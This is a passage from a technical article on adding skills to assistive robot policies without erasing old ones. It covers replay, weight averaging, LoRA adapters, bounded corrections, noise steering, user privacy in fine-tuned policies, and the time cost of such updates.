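| Stack bowls | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Hang a cup | 97.5 | 0 | 95 |
| Press a button | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Fold a towel | 52 | 32 | 96 |
| Push a box | 85 | 85 | 95 |
| Average | 86.9 | 31.4 | 97.2 |

Replay means mixing recordings of earlier tasks into the new training. Without it, the robot could no longer hang a cup after learning three more tasks. A two-armed robot showed a similar result across five tasks, averaging 38.3 without replay and 97.2 with it.

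These updates were larger than most homes would need. Each used hundreds of demonstrations and 4,000 training steps that could change every weight. A single update with 50 demonstrations will probably do less damage, but a robot that gets a new skill every few months also goes through a sequence of updates.

Yadav and colleagues measured the side effects of a smaller update. In simulation, the longer they fine-tuned on about 45 demonstrations of one task, the more the robot lost its other skills, and eventually it got worse at the new task too. Training more gently slowed the loss but left the robot less able to cope with changed scenes. On the real arm, they report checking 44 other tasks, but the trials they list add up to 44 and cover only 17 instructions, with two to four attempts each. That is enough to notice a collapse, but could easily miss a drop in a skill's success rate from 95%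 to 80%.

### Keeping old skills during training

*PHASER* (2026) sorts the remedies for forgetting into three groups: replaying old data, limiting how much the weights can change, and putting new skills into separate adapters.

Replay has the strongest evidence. When Zhu and colleagues kept only 2% as many recordings as a task's full set, which by their formula comes to about ten in all, performance on earlier tasks did not drop on average. With one recording per earlier task, it dropped 9 points. The share of training batches that contained old recordings also mattered. At 5%, performance on earlier tasks dropped 21 points, while at 20% it did not drop. At 50%, the robot remembered earlier tasks well but learned new ones less well.

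*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) also found in simulation that large pretrained models forget little if they rehearse some old data. With only 0.2% of the old data stored, however, the models forgot almost everything. Zhu and colleagues always kept at least one whole recording per task, which may explain why their smallest store did better.

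Replay requires the old recordings, and companies don't always release the data behind their models. A technician who has only the weights would have to record the existing skills again before adding a new one.

Yadav and colleagues propose a method that works without old data. They average the weights from before and after fine-tuning:

θ = (1 − α) · θ_before + α · θ_after

The averaged policy is the same as the original at α = 0 and the fine-tuned one at α = 1. The value of α was chosen by testing a few values in one changed scene, then used in other scenes. There, the averaged policy scored close to 80% on the whiteboard task and above 60% on the plates task. It also did as well as the original on the other tasks, and mixing old data into the fine-tuning improved it further.

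Averaging weights works only when the two sets are close enough. When Aissi and colleagues averaged a robot policy with the vision-language model it came from, the robot failed every task at α = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. They had to break the difference between the two models' weights into many components and learn a separate α for each. This raised the score on questions about pictures from 8.2% to 48.7% and kept success on robot tasks at 88% to 93%.

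A more direct way to stay close to the original is to limit the distance the weights may move:

‖θ − θ_before‖ ≤ γ

*MAPS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea more strictly in some parts of the network than in others. It keeps the layers that process images closest to their original weights and lets the later language layers change more. In one simulated test, freezing one of the two image networks raised success on familiar tasks from 13.5% to 30.5%, whereas freezing the language layers reduced it to zero. These models were still learning to control a robot, so the figures may not carry over to a finished policy. Even when weight changes are limited, small changes across many weights can add up to a large change in one of the arm's movements.

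Freezing a model's whole vision-language part and training only its action network works better for some models than others. Chand and Villa Floran found that it changed the success rates of GR00T N1.5 through N1.7 by at most 6 points, but cut π0.5's success on long tasks from 98% to 47%. A plausible explanation is that GR00T's developers had also largely frozen the vision-language part during the original training, while the two parts of π0.5 had learned together. The models differ in other ways too, so this explanation is unproven.

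Engineers can also cause forgetting by accident in the code around the network. A robot model outputs numbers on a standard scale, which software converts into movement. An output of 0.5 might mean 5 cm for the old tasks but 2 cm after engineers recalculate the scale from new data. Zhu and colleagues got the best results when they kept the scale from the first task throughout. An update should leave this conversion alone unless the new task needs movements outside its range.

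### Options between a frozen and a retrained policy

**Small adapter weights.** Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves each large weight matrix W in place and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W_new = W + B·A

If the weight matrix W has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, it contains about 4.2 million weights. With a rank of 16, B and A together contain 65,536, or 1.6% as many. Engineers train only B and A, and can switch them off at any time to restore the original network exactly.

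In *Actions as Language*, Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to turn a vision-language model into a robot policy that kept over 85% of the model's performance on questions about pictures. They first rewrote the robot's movements as text, such as "move forward by 4.2 centimeters", so that the new training data resembled the model's original training data. However, a LoRA adapter can still overfit to one kitchen, even though it has few weights. LoRA was among the methods that did badly in changed scenes in tests by Yadav and colleagues.

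The main advantage of an adapter for an assistive robot is that it can be switched on and off. If ordinary code loads the drawer adapter only when the robot opens drawers, feeding still uses the original weights, so its tests remain valid. Engineers then need to test drawer opening and confirm that the adapter is off before the arm approaches the user's mouth.

**A size-limited correction.** Instead of changing the policy, engineers can train a small second network that adjusts its output:

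action = base action + clip(Δ, −b, b)

The function clip cuts any correction larger than b down to b. This bound applies to each action separately, so small corrections can accumulate. If each action moves the gripper, the arm can drift 6 cm in two seconds at 15 actions per second with b set to 2 mm. The software therefore also needs a limit on the total deviation.

This option works well for rocking a stuck drawer. A total deviation of 5 mm to either side may be enough to free the drawer, and at a stiffness of 200 newtons per meter it adds only about 1 newton of sideways force. But a correction this small could not let the robot open a cabinet with a different kind of latch.

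Earlier tests of the base policy remain partly valid when small corrections are added to its movements. If the base movement passed a cup with 3 cm to spare, shifting it by 5 mm still leaves 2.5 cm. But the base policy takes new camera images after each correction and may respond with a movement it would not otherwise have made. Engineers therefore have to test the policy and the corrections together, and apply the hard limits to the corrected action.

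Suppose a diffusion policy opens a sticking drawer in three of 20 attempts because the noise it starts from sometimes leads to a pull at a better angle. A small program can learn which starting noise works and use it every time, without changing the policy's weights. Zhao and colleagues did something similar by mixing a remembered movement into the noise. *Zero-Shot VLA Adaptation with Retrieved Guidance* (2026) also guides a frozen π0.5 with stored demonstrations, using a method meant to avoid filling the model's limited input.

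Noise steering can make a rare success common, but only if some starting noise already leads to the required movement. If the robot never opens the drawer in 20 attempts with random starting noise, the true success rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. After 100 attempts without a success, the upper limit is 3%, and teaching the skill is probably a better use of time.

The same mechanism can make a rare mistake common. If one in 1,000 random starts leads to a harmful movement, 300 tests will probably miss it, but a steering program might choose that start every day. Engineers can reduce this risk by allowing only starts from a short list and testing each in many scenes. The list then works like a setting with fixed permitted values, except that the same start can lead to different movements when the scene changes.

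| Option | Earlier results that still hold | What engineers need to test |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA adapter | Everything that runs with the adapter off | Every task that runs with it on, and the switch |
| Size-limited correction | Clearances larger than the total correction, as a rough guide; hard limits applied after the correction | The corrected task from start to finish |
| Chosen starting noise | Tasks that still use random noise; hard limits | Each permitted start, in varied scenes |
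| Averaged or fully fine-tuned weights | Hard limits outside the network | Every task |

### What a fine-tuned policy reveals about its user

A policy that has learned someone's habits can also reveal them. Christie, Parekh and Losey (2025) point out in *Fine-Tuning Robot Policies While Maintaining User Privacy* that this can happen even when the training data is protected, because anyone who obtains the fine-tuned policy can run it and watch what the robot does. A robot trained to prepare one person's dinners will show which foods that person eats, and an assistive robot could similarly reveal which arm its user cannot move.

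Their method, PRoP, locks the personal behavior behind a key, such as a password. A small network turns the key into a list of multipliers δ, which changes how a layer of the policy processes its input z:

z_next = f(W · diag(δ) · z + b)

Here W and b are the layer's ordinary weights and f is a fixed function. During training, the policy learns to produce the personal behavior with the right key and the general behavior with any other key or none. Training includes wrong keys that differ only slightly from the right one, so that an attacker can't get gradually closer to the right key by guessing.

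Twelve people ordered a sandwich from a robot arm in a mock kitchen. The researchers then ran the trained policies with each person's key, a random key and a key that differed from theirs by one bit. On average, PRoP matched orders to keys better than two simpler networks, but it was not significantly better than both. It leaked significantly less than one of them. In an image-sorting simulation, one network could serve about 16 users before its performance declined.

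The method creates a safety problem for assistive robots. If a user mistypes the password or the system doesn't recognize their voice, the robot returns to its general behavior, which may be too fast or too forceful for that user. Personal speed and force limits should therefore remain outside the locked network, and the general behavior has to be cautious enough for everyone. Adding a user also changes weights that the others share, so the robot needs retesting for every user.

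A preference note is easier to read than a set of weights. Anyone who opens the file can see "avoid the rash near the elbow", but they would have to run a fine-tuned policy in a suitable scene to learn anything from it. However, a note is also easier to protect, because the robot can store it encrypted and decrypt it briefly when needed. Running a whole policy in encrypted form is impractical, since Christie and colleagues found that it could be up to ten million times slower.

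Users can also read, correct and delete individual notes. If the robot's network is retrained instead, they can't inspect what it has learned about them, and removing one habit may require training it again without the relevant recordings. If the robot goes to another household, the owner can erase the notes, object memory and stored demonstrations, leaving a base policy that contains nothing personal.

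Even when preferences are stored as notes, anyone who can start the robot with the user's profile loaded can see those preferences in how it moves. Stored demonstrations may reveal the most, because they can contain pictures of the user's home and body. Fine-tuning also needs such recordings, and they often have to be sent elsewhere for processing. Zhu and colleagues, for example, trained on eight data-center processors, which users would not have at home.

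### Comparing the cost with the benefit

Suppose the drawer can't be repaired and takes up three minutes of a caregiver's time each day. Recording 50 demonstrations at two minutes each takes 100 minutes, and 300 test trials at the same rate take another 600. It would take 700/3 ≈ 233 days, or nearly eight months, to save as much time as this work took, not counting the training or the tests of other tasks.

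If 100 users have the same problem, the manufacturer can add the skill to the base policy and test the new version once. The 700 minutes then come to seven minutes per user, which each household recovers in three days. The demonstrations would have to cover many kinds of drawers, so the actual total would be more than 700 minutes, but the time per user would still be much lower. Common missing skills therefore belong in the next version of the base policy, and fine-tuning for a single home makes sense mainly for needs that few other users share.

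Time saved is a poor measure of a personal update's value to someone who lives alone and can't reach their medicine without the robot. Their need can justify the update even if it takes weeks of testing. Engineers should start with an adapter or a bounded correction, because these leave the original policy available. If the new skill fails, the robot can return to that tested policy the same day.
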